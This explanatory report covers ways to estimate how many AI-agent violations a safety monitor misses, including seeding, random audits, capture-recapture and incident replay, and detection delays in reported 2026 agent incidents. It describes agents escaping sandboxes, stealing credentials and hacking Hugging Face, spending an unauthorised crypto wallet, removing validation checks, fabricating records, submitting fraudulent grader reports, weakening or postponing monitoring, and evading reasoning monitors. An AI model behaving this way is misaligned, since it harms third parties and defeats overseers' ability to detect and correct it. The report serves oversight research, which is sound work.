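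estimated total = D × s / f

Suppose staff plant 40 violations and the monitor flags 30, a recall of 75%. If the monitor also detects 45 real violations, the estimated total of real violations is 45 × 40/30 = 60, so it missed about 15.

The ministry's true number of undetected violations was 55. The estimate is too low because the staff sent fake transcripts straight to the monitor, so every planted violation had a record and was examined. Of the 55 real violations, 20 left no record, and another 20 left records that the monitor never examined. The test could measure only the remaining 15, which the monitor examined and cleared.

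Staff could instead make agents carry out harmless violations on the live systems, for example by opening a dummy draft budget. These would have to get through all three stages, like real ones. If the monitor flagged 18 of 40, the estimated recall would be 45% and the estimated total 100, which is correct. This works only if staff spread the planted violations across the ministry's systems roughly as real ones occur, including systems not connected to the monitor.

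Chance also matters with so few cases. For 30 flagged out of 40, a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 60% to 86%. Flagging 300 out of 400 planted cases would narrow it to between 71% and 79%.

Planting more violations does not correct for kinds that nobody thought to plant. Suppose 80 of 100 real violations resemble the planted ones, and the monitor catches 75% of those but only 10% of the other 20. It catches 60 + 2 = 62, so its true recall is 62%. The seeding test would still estimate recall at 75%, and planting thousands more of the same kinds would narrow the margin of error around that estimate without bringing it closer to 62%.

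OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI then paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Sets of planted violations tend to grow in the same way, with each new kind added after it has already happened once.

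Having other AI agents search for new kinds of violations can reveal them earlier. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a large amount of computing power to change a model's tasks and surroundings, observe what it does, and adapt their next attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its safeguards would detect those failures. The search widens the range of planted violations, but it covers only what the auditor agents provoke.

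The difficulty of the planted violations also affects the result. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of 17 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. The agents often failed through clumsy mistakes, such as mentioning the secret goal in a public message. A test full of such mistakes would make a monitor look better than it is, so the researchers compared monitors using only attacks in which the harmful task succeeded.

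The best monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.87. This is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To catch most attacks, such a monitor would also wrongly flag more than one in five harmless actions. Any recall figure from seeding should therefore be reported with the false positive rate, because lowering the alert threshold raises both. Recall also depends on what information the monitor receives. A monitor that was given the agent's private reasoning detected nearly every attack. These models date from 2025, so the scores don't describe current monitors.

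OpenAI tests its own monitors partly with simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. According to Diario TI, monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that Sol did better partly because it had tuned the monitor's instructions for that model. Such a comparison can be useful even when the planted cases are unrealistic, since all three monitors faced the same test. But it doesn't measure what share of real violations the best monitor catches, and OpenAI did not publish the detection rates.

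### Auditing what the monitor cleared

In a random audit, someone closely examines a random sample of the sessions that the monitor didn't flag and uses the number of violations found to estimate how many the rest contain. The audit doesn't need a list of violations in advance.

Often the number found is zero, which doesn't mean that there are none. If a share p of the unflagged sessions contain a violation, the chance that a random sample of n sessions contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

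(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no violation in 5,000 sampled sessions, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. Among a million unflagged sessions, there could be up to 600.

That bound is often too loose to be very useful. Suppose again that the ministry's agents run a million sessions in a year, of which 100 contain a violation, and the monitor flags 90 of those. An auditor examines 5,000 of the unflagged sessions at ten minutes each, which takes more than 800 hours. The sample will probably contain none of the 10 missed violations, so the auditor can conclude only that the monitor missed at most about 600, and that recall is at least 90/690, or 13%. The actual recall is 90%. To show that recall was at least 80%, the auditor would have to examine about 133,000 sessions and find no violations.

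Auditors make better use of their time by sampling more heavily where violations would do the most damage. Suppose 20,000 of the sessions involve the folder that holds the draft budget. If the auditor examines 2,500 of those and 2,500 of the others, and finds no violations in either group, the bound for the sensitive group is 3/2,500 × 20,000 = 24 violations. The bound for the other 980,000 sessions rises to nearly 1,200. The ministry accepts a looser bound overall to get a much tighter one for the permission it cares about most.

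The auditor also misses violations, so the upper bound becomes 3/(n × r), where r is the auditor's recall. At a recall of 60%, the bound for a million sessions rises from 600 to 1,000. The ministry can estimate r by planting known violations among the sampled sessions, though this has the same limits as any other seeding test.

A human auditor may be no better than the monitor. In SHADE-Arena, people who read the raw transcripts took an average of 103 minutes per transcript and reached an AUC of only 0.65. At that speed, auditing 5,000 sessions would take about 8,600 hours, and finding no violations would still be weak evidence that none occurred. People may do better on ordinary cases, because the SHADE-Arena transcripts contained deliberate sabotage hidden in complicated work.

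OpenAI's probes pass a random 5% of unflagged activity to later layers, which provides an audit sample of this kind. Each violation the probes miss has a 1 in 20 chance of being sampled, so each one found in the sample represents about 20. If the later layers confirmed six violations in the sample, the estimate would be 6/0.05 = 120 missed by the probes. The 95% interval would be wide, from about 44 to 260, because six is a small count. If the later layers caught only 60% of the violations they received, the estimate would rise to 200.

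This sample measures only the probes, not the whole monitor. The reviewer model clears most of what it receives, and its wrongful clearances can't be found from a sample that the same model has judged. The sample also doesn't cover internal Codex use or the most advanced training runs, which skip the probes. For those, OpenAI would need to take a separate random sample of sessions that the reviewer model had cleared and examine each one more thoroughly.

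OpenAI's audits of current internal traffic could reveal kinds of violation that its simulated attacks leave out, if it samples sessions at random from the traffic that the monitor cleared. Outsiders can't calculate even an upper bound on how many violations the monitor missed without knowing how many sessions OpenAI examined and how well the auditors recognised violations.

Examining every session eliminates sampling error. Anthropic came close to doing this for evaluation runs. According to The Next Web, it audited 141,006 of them after OpenAI's first incident became public and found the incidents it then disclosed. After a full review, the only violations left to estimate are those the reviewers failed to recognise and those that left no record.

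A sample also can't represent sessions that had no chance of being in it. A random sample of any size from the traffic that OpenAI monitored in July would have missed the agent traffic that never went to the monitor. METR and Redwood Research also found ways for an agent to avoid examination. Diario TI explains that the monitor ran only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept acting could postpone the check indefinitely. The ministry should therefore draw its sample from the independent records it uses to check coverage rather than from the monitor's log.

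### Comparing two detectors

A method called capture-recapture can estimate how many violations went undetected if two detectors search the same activity separately. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose the monitor finds 40 violations and a team of auditors finds 15, with 12 found by both. The monitor found 12 of the auditors' 15, so its estimated recall is 12/15, or 80%. If its 40 finds are 80% of the total, the total is 50. In general, with a found by one detector, b by the other and m by both,

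estimated total = a × b / m = 40 × 15 / 12 = 50

Together the two detectors found 40 + 15 − 12 = 43 different violations, so both missed about 7 of the estimated 50. This estimate is uncertain because the counts are small. A rough 95% interval for the total runs from 43, the number already found, to about 59.

The calculation assumes that the second detector is no more likely to catch a violation the first one caught than any other violation. Real detectors rarely meet this condition, because some violations are easier to recognise than others. Suppose there are 100 violations, 50 easy and 50 hard. The monitor and the auditors each catch 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, independently within each group.

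| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by the monitor | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by the auditors | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 74 |

Pooling all the violations gives an estimated total of 50 × 50/34, or about 74. The two detectors found 66 different violations, so the ministry would conclude that about 8 had escaped both, when in fact 34 had. The estimate is too low because both detectors find most of the easy violations, which makes the overlap large and the monitor's recall seem higher than it is.

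The size of the error depends on how often the detectors succeed together. Let p and q be their recalls, N the true total, and c the amount by which the share found by both exceeds p × q. The estimate will then be about

N × pq / (pq + c)

In the table, p and q are both 0.5 and 34% of the violations are caught by both detectors, so c is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 and the estimate is 100 × 0.25/0.34 = 74. The estimate is right when c is zero and too high when c is negative, which happens if the detectors specialise in different kinds of violation.

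The separate estimates for easy and hard violations in the table's last row are both correct, so the ministry could improve its estimate by making separate calculations for, say, file deletions and file reads, if it expects one to be harder to notice. But with only two hard violations found by both detectors, that part of the estimate would be very uncertain. And if neither detector can recognise some kind of violation, no calculation based on their finds will include it.

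Two detectors that use different evidence are more likely to miss different violations. Users' reactions, for example, don't depend on a model recognising the violation in the transcript. But users react only to what they notice, and a user who receives a good summary has no reason to object to a file read she never learns about.

In March 2026, OpenAI said its monitor for internal coding agents had flagged every case that employees reported, according to IT Brief UK. This claim in effect compares two detectors, the monitor and the employees. In the formula, the employees' b cases were all among the monitor's a, so the overlap m equals b and the estimated total is a × b/b = a, which, taken literally, would mean the monitor missed nothing.

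How much this proves depends on how many cases employees report and what kind. If employees had reported 10 cases, the monitor could have missed up to 26% of violations of that kind and still had a 5% chance of catching all 10. With 100 cases, the bound would fall to about 3%. People notice a deleted branch or a strange message, and a monitor that reads the whole transcript will probably notice those too. But an employee may not notice that an agent read a file outside the task, and then there is no report to compare with the monitor's result. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the violations that are hardest to notice.

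OpenAI said that it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's false negatives on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get past the monitor. Many of the monitor's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts already came from red-teaming. Anyone using the formula would have to remove those alerts first, because employees doing ordinary work had no chance to report them.

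Comparison with a different detector gave a much worse result. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that outside researchers had found a two-month campaign by agents on a public website that OpenAI's monitoring had missed. It wrote that manual audits and outsiders had found the breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic up to then, and that automated detection had found none. If b is the number of those breakouts, m is zero and the formula gives no finite total.

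The Hugging Face attack doesn't contradict the March statement, because it began in evaluations that the monitor did not cover. The monitor didn't misjudge activity it had reviewed. Breakouts that outsiders discover are also a biased sample. They are mainly the ones that companies failed to stop, so they make the monitor look worse, while employees' reports make it look better. A fair estimate needs a second detector that searches a defined body of activity whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and a random audit comes closest to that.

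### Replaying a known incident

In a replay, engineers run the current monitor on the record of a past incident and check whether and when it raises an alert. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. In the replay, the monitor alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after that point. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff enough time to interrupt the agents.

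The replay is good evidence that the new monitor can recognise this sequence of events. It also works as a regression test, which engineers repeat after every change to check that an old fault hasn't returned. If a later version of the monitor missed the incident, OpenAI would know that a change had broken the monitor.

As a measure of recall, one incident is worth very little. If a monitor flags all n incidents in a replay, and each is a fair random draw from the violations of interest, the 95% lower bound on its recall is

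0.05^(1/n)

For one incident this is 5%. For 10 it is 74%, and it takes 59 incidents without a miss to reach 95%.

Past incidents are also not a random sample of violations, because only those that someone discovered are available for replay. OpenAI's engineers also expanded the monitor after studying the case on which they then tested it, so it could pass that test without being able to detect other violations. Engineers could deal with part of the problem by setting some incidents aside and testing the finished monitor on those.

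Long incidents are easier to detect than short ones because the monitor has more chances to raise an alert. If a monitor had only a 5% chance of flagging each action, independently of the others, it would flag at least one of 100 actions 99.4% of the time. The ministry's agent opens the draft budget in a single tool call, so the same monitor would have only a 5% chance of flagging it. A replay of the Hugging Face incident can't show how well OpenAI's monitor would detect a violation that small.

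OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to one research model, which the company used only internally and which was running under reduced safeguards. Another model might do the same thing but reveal less in its reasoning.

Replay doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that raised an alert every 30 minutes, whatever the agents were doing, would have passed this test. To rule that out, engineers have to run the same monitor, with the same settings, on many ordinary sessions. They also have to assume how a tired security officer would have responded to an alert, because a recording can only show when it would have arrived. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of OpenAI's reconstruction.

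OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model simulates the results of tool calls, using a copy of the code repository and the calls recorded in the original session, so the agent can act differently from the original. Applied to a recorded incident, this method could produce many variations, some of which the monitor might miss. Its weakness is that an inconsistent tool result can let the model detect that the situation is artificial and change how it behaves.

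A real case from September 2026 avoids some of these problems. Business Today reports that a model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI's monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. OpenAI could not have tuned the monitor on this event in advance, and this time people did respond. But the case became known because the monitor caught it. It adds one to the number of detected violations, D, but doesn't help estimate the number missed, M, so nobody can calculate recall from it.

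### When the model changes

A recall estimate applies to one monitor watching one model. OpenAI evaluates how easily monitors can recognise bad behaviour in each model, during training and before release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. A monitor that caught 80% of planted violations by the older model might therefore catch fewer by the newer one.

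OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. This makes seeding harder, because staff usually have to stage a situation that provokes the violation. If the model recognises that the situation is staged, its reasoning and actions may differ from those in a real violation, which could bias the estimate in either direction. In an OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what one might expect.

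A change in recall can also look like a change in behaviour. Suppose the ministry's monitor detected 40 violations last year and 10 this year, after a new model took over. Violations may have fallen from 50 to about 12 while recall stayed at 80%, or the new model may have still committed 50 while recall fell from 80% to 20%. Only a new estimate of recall can distinguish these cases, because the monitor detects 10 violations in both.

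The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model had the highest rate of cheating METR had recorded among publicly tested models. METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious the cheating was, since more serious problems would then probably be noticed too. But if later models showed far fewer problems, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. The reassurance also depends on serious violations being about as visible as cheating on a software test. Inferring from two detectors' agreement that they missed little requires the same kind of assumption, which fails if they have the same blind spots.

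Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Its answer to the first question depends on its answer to the second. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

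## How long detection took in the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI companies took 15 minutes to detect some agent violations and three months to detect others. The slowest cases were mostly found when someone reviewed old records. Both fast and slow detections count equally toward a monitor's recall, but after three months it is usually too late to stop the agent.

### From the violation to the people affected

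Detection delay is the time from a violation until someone able to respond recognizes it. Harm can continue after that, so the full response has four stages. For example, the finance ministry's agent might email the draft budget to an outsider at 18:00 on a Friday.

| Stage | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Violation to alert | The monitor examines the record and raises an alert at 18:10 on Friday | 10 minutes |
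| Alert to human review | A security officer reads the alert at 09:00 on Monday | 62 hours 50 minutes |
| Review to containment | The officer ends the session and withdraws the agent's credential at 09:30 | 30 minutes |
| Containment to telling those affected | The ministry informs the departments whose figures leaked at 09:30 on Wednesday | 2 days |

The monitor accounts for only 10 minutes of the 63-hour detection delay. Doubling its speed would save five minutes, whereas having an officer on call at weekends could save more than two days. An organisation that knows only the total delay can't tell which change would help more.

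The first stage takes some time even with a good monitor. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews actions asynchronously, so the agent can keep working during the review.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives times to the minute for many of the events, including several warnings in the weeks before the attack.

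OpenAI meant the agents in many of its training runs and evaluations to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May, agents began leaving messages for each other in an internal service that stored software packages. The first asked for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used the same service to reach the internet.

An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access at about that time. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. If the team could have stopped the runs, the violations count as detected in May, after a short delay, and the failure came afterwards. If it could not, the detection delay continued until the information reached someone who could.

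The next warning came on 27 June and did reach people who could respond. A cybersecurity tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network for machines that would accept connections. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and found that the agents were also using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

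The monitor had raised a correct alert and people had reviewed it, so the failure occurred between review and containment. Responders expect a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking, which may have made the wrong decision easier. They may also not have known that agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before.

The agents kept that access for more than a week. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI took the service offline only after it crashed late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. Staff trying to restore it the next day found an unauthorised administrator account. They removed the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

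Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

The rebuild had erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, even though responders had identified it on 27 June. Each team investigated a different symptom: unusual internet access in May, a network scan in June and a crashed service in July. A record linking the three might have shown that the same activity was continuing.

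### The attack and the alert that followed

Early on 11 July, agents obtained credentials from the production systems that run Hugging Face's public service. By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A security team that reviewed its alerts once a day could have missed that whole escalation until it was over.

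Hugging Face detected the attack itself and, according to Tom's Hardware, ended it two days later. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool flagged unusual requests from accounts linked to the package service. The alert concerned the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, which was under way by then, rather than the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

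| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access (8 July) to OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 11 days 12 hours |
| First Hugging Face secrets obtained (11 July) to the same alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert to the first action to stop the evaluations | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First Hugging Face secrets obtained to OpenAI informing Hugging Face (20 July) | About 9 days |

A Tom's Hardware headline gives the last interval as ten days, which fits an end point of OpenAI's public statement on 21 July better than the private contact on 20 July.

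The alert was partly luck. OpenAI says the activity that triggered it did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, that alert would not have occurred. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack through the server name, but nobody knows how long that would have taken.

Agents also did damage in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first action to stop the evaluations. About two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

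OpenAI has since set itself much shorter limits, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If responders had been paged at 12:03 on 19 July and had followed this rule, they would have paused the agents by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

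The rule would also have required the responders to pause the evaluation on 27 June, because the alert that day was correct. But the rule still depends on judgement, since responders who regard network scans as normal in a hacking test could class the alert as false and let the run continue.

### Why OpenAI's monitors were not running

OpenAI already had monitors that examined models' reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says it had focused on coding agents rather than research workloads. The cybersecurity tool covered part of the research network, but it searched for suspicious network and account activity and did not examine what the agents were planning.

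OpenAI also ran the evaluations with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. That is a good reason to remove a gate, since a model that is blocked from carrying out an attack will score below its ability. But it is a much weaker reason to leave out a monitor that only examines the transcript and alerts a person, because such a monitor doesn't affect the score unless someone intervenes.

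The evaluations were also a likely place for violations. OpenAI had asked the models to break into software, allowed them to work for a very long time, and set them some tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI could have identified the unsolved tasks and the longest runs in advance, and monitored those first if it could not monitor everything.

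In OpenAI's later replay, its current monitor raised an alert more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had already received warnings in May and June and let the activity continue. A better monitor would have raised an alert sooner, but it would not by itself have shortened the eight days between the June alert and OpenAI's decision to take the package service offline.

### Minutes with a monitor, months with an audit

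The table lists the Hugging Face attack alongside other incidents for which at least some dates are known. Every violation in the table took effect before anyone recognised it.

| Incident | Violation | Recognised | Who noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | Late July | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | Detected after about 3 to 4 months in the earliest case |
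| Unauthorised messages and internet access at OpenAI | From May | Late May, then 27 June | An internal team, then a security tool | Detected, but not contained until 5 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | Detected after 44 to 74 days |
| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | OpenAI | Detected after 67 to 96 days |
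| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | During the attack by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face | Detected by the victim before OpenAI linked it to its own agents |
| Data leaving a UK AI Security Institute test system | During a test | Within an hour | A monitor | Detected and contained within an hour |
| OpenAI training run that reached the internet through a DNS fault | September | Within about 18 minutes | A monitor | Detected while the run was under way |

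The ranges are there because some dates are known only approximately. For example, OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after 18 June.

In the last two cases, monitors running at the time led to recognition within an hour. In the September case, 15 of the 18 minutes passed before the alert. The hour in the UK case can't be divided this way because it includes containment.

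When violations were found in old records, much of the delay came before anyone looked for them. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. It began reviewing its evaluations after OpenAI's involvement in the Hugging Face attack became public on 21 July. A breach on 30 April would therefore have gone undetected for at least 82 days, however obvious it was in the transcript. Google also found breaches by reviewing past tests, and Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

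These long delays are therefore poor evidence that the violations were hard to recognise. Some of the signs were fairly plain. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that, in June, downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Its reasoning contained repeated questions about whether its actions were ethical, so the transcript had held a usable warning since June. A second model that graded its answers marked some correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the behaviour.

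In a similar case, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the funds to complete a task. Its reasoning text included a question about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the money was "effectively abandoned". A reviewer with that text would have had good reason to investigate on 26 June, but OpenAI did not find the payment until September.

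Detection delay also differs from *dwell time*, which security companies use to measure how long an intruder has access to a system before being detected. The agents had administrator access to OpenAI's package service from 26 June until staff discovered it on 5 July, a dwell time of about nine days. If an agent takes a file and finishes its task an hour later, its dwell time may be an hour by a strict count, even if nobody recognises the theft for two months. Comparing that two-month detection delay with an intruder's two months inside a network would exaggerate how long the agent could act. The leaked file may still do harm during those two months, because its owner doesn't know it has leaked.

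### OpenAI's incident page

OpenAI lists cases of misbehaviour by its models on a public page. It described six on 16 September, and Forlini counted 19 a month later. Most occurred in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. The four cases it added in mid-October all occurred in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

The most recent of the 19 incidents occurred on 6 October, when a model OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. Forlini's article appeared on 16 October, so OpenAI had noticed and published the case within ten days.

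Forlini dates the oldest case to January, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) had earlier reported that models uploaded data or an image to public websites in October and January without asking the user. If the October date is correct, more than ten months passed before OpenAI published the case. Neither article gives the date OpenAI noticed it, so readers cannot tell how much of that time was detection delay.

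The number of known cases has kept growing as OpenAI reviews its records. By late August, it had studied millions of past runs with monitors improved using lessons from the Hugging Face attack, and it has since added more cases to the page. California sued the company in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That figure is an allegation in a lawsuit and may rest on a broader definition than OpenAI's, so the difference between 80 and 19 is not a count of cases that OpenAI concealed.

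### Telling the people affected

People outside the company can protect themselves only once they know about a violation. Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials early because it had detected the attack itself, but the owner of the cryptocurrency wallet may have had no warning.

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has compiled 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. That interval combines all four stages, so it doesn't show how long detection took. An organisation that detected a violation on day 1 would have the same interval as one that detected it on day 69 if both published on day 70.

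In OpenAI's wallet case, the payment took place on 26 June, OpenAI discovered it in September, and the company disclosed it publicly in the week ending 16 October. Detection took 67 to 96 days and disclosure took another 12 to 45, so most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the payment.

In September, OpenAI adopted deadlines for publishing incidents. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI must publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation, often because they involve outsiders, can take longer. The deadlines apply only after someone flags a case, so a June violation that an employee noticed in September could meet the six-day deadline and still become public three months after it happened.

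A quick notice may also be incomplete. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes Hugging Face's first announcement, on 16 July, which reported access to limited internal data while the company was still assessing the effect on customers. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected part of its account of the outside organisations involved on 30 July. The 16 July notice was more useful to someone who needed to replace a password than a complete one would have been 11 days later.

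An organisation can also recognise a violation and decide not to disclose it. In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so almost anyone who checked its history would have noticed the change.

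OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the case. In a statement quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the posts similar to misbehaviour it had already described. This suggests that OpenAI knew about the posts before the researchers published, although the statement gives no date. Outsiders may therefore have learned of the case late because of a decision about disclosure as well as a failure of monitoring. OpenAI also said it was still notifying others whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

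Legal duties might not have made much difference. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. He argued for extending them because a voluntary scheme lets companies choose what to disclose.

### Delays that are still running

A table of incidents can include only violations that someone has detected. Those that take longest to detect are the least likely to be included, so the delays in the table are usually shorter than those for violations as a whole.

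Suppose ten violations occur at the ministry on the first day of every month. It recognises five of them after 15 days and the other five after 300. By the end of the year, it has recognised all 60 of the violations that take 15 days to recognise, but only 15 of the 60 that take 300 days, which are those from January, February and March.

| | All violations | Those recognised by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
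| Number | 120 | 75 |
| Share that take 300 days | 50% | 20% |
| Average delay | 157.5 days | 72 days |

The ministry would calculate an average detection time of 72 days, less than half the true figure. Detection would also appear to have become faster, averaging 157.5 days for known violations from the first three months and only 15 days for those from April onwards. This difference appears because the slow-to-detect violations from later months haven't been found yet, not because the ministry's monitoring changed in April.

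OpenAI took months to find several violations from June 2026, but recognised the September training incident within minutes and published the grader's misconduct in October within ten days. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in between, so it is plausible that detection really improved. But a violation on 30 September that took as long to find as the wallet payment would be found in December at the earliest. Until then, any list of September's violations could include only those detected quickly.

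Detection could also take longer if models' reasoning reveals less about misconduct, or if agents weaken the monitoring itself. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti AI disattivano i controlli* describes two incidents in which agents weakened monitoring during internal coding work at OpenAI.

Planted violations avoid part of this problem because the ministry knows when each one happened, even if nobody has found it. If it planted 40 and its staff recognised 30 within a day, it could report that 75% were detected within a day and that the other 10 were still undetected after, say, 90 days. An average detection time for the 30 alone would leave out the slowest quarter.

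Public lists of real incidents do not start from a known total. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws mostly on what companies have published, including 21 cases from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI article. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

Some violations may never be detected because the record that would reveal them does not exist. In November 2025, OpenAI made a configuration error while reorganising the software behind its developer platform, and part of the platform stopped publishing entries to customers' audit logs. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring of those logs, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries. It learned of the problem from customers on 19 February 2026, between 81 and 110 days after it began. A customer could now discover the gap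 in its log, but the log would not show any misuse of its account through the affected services during those months.
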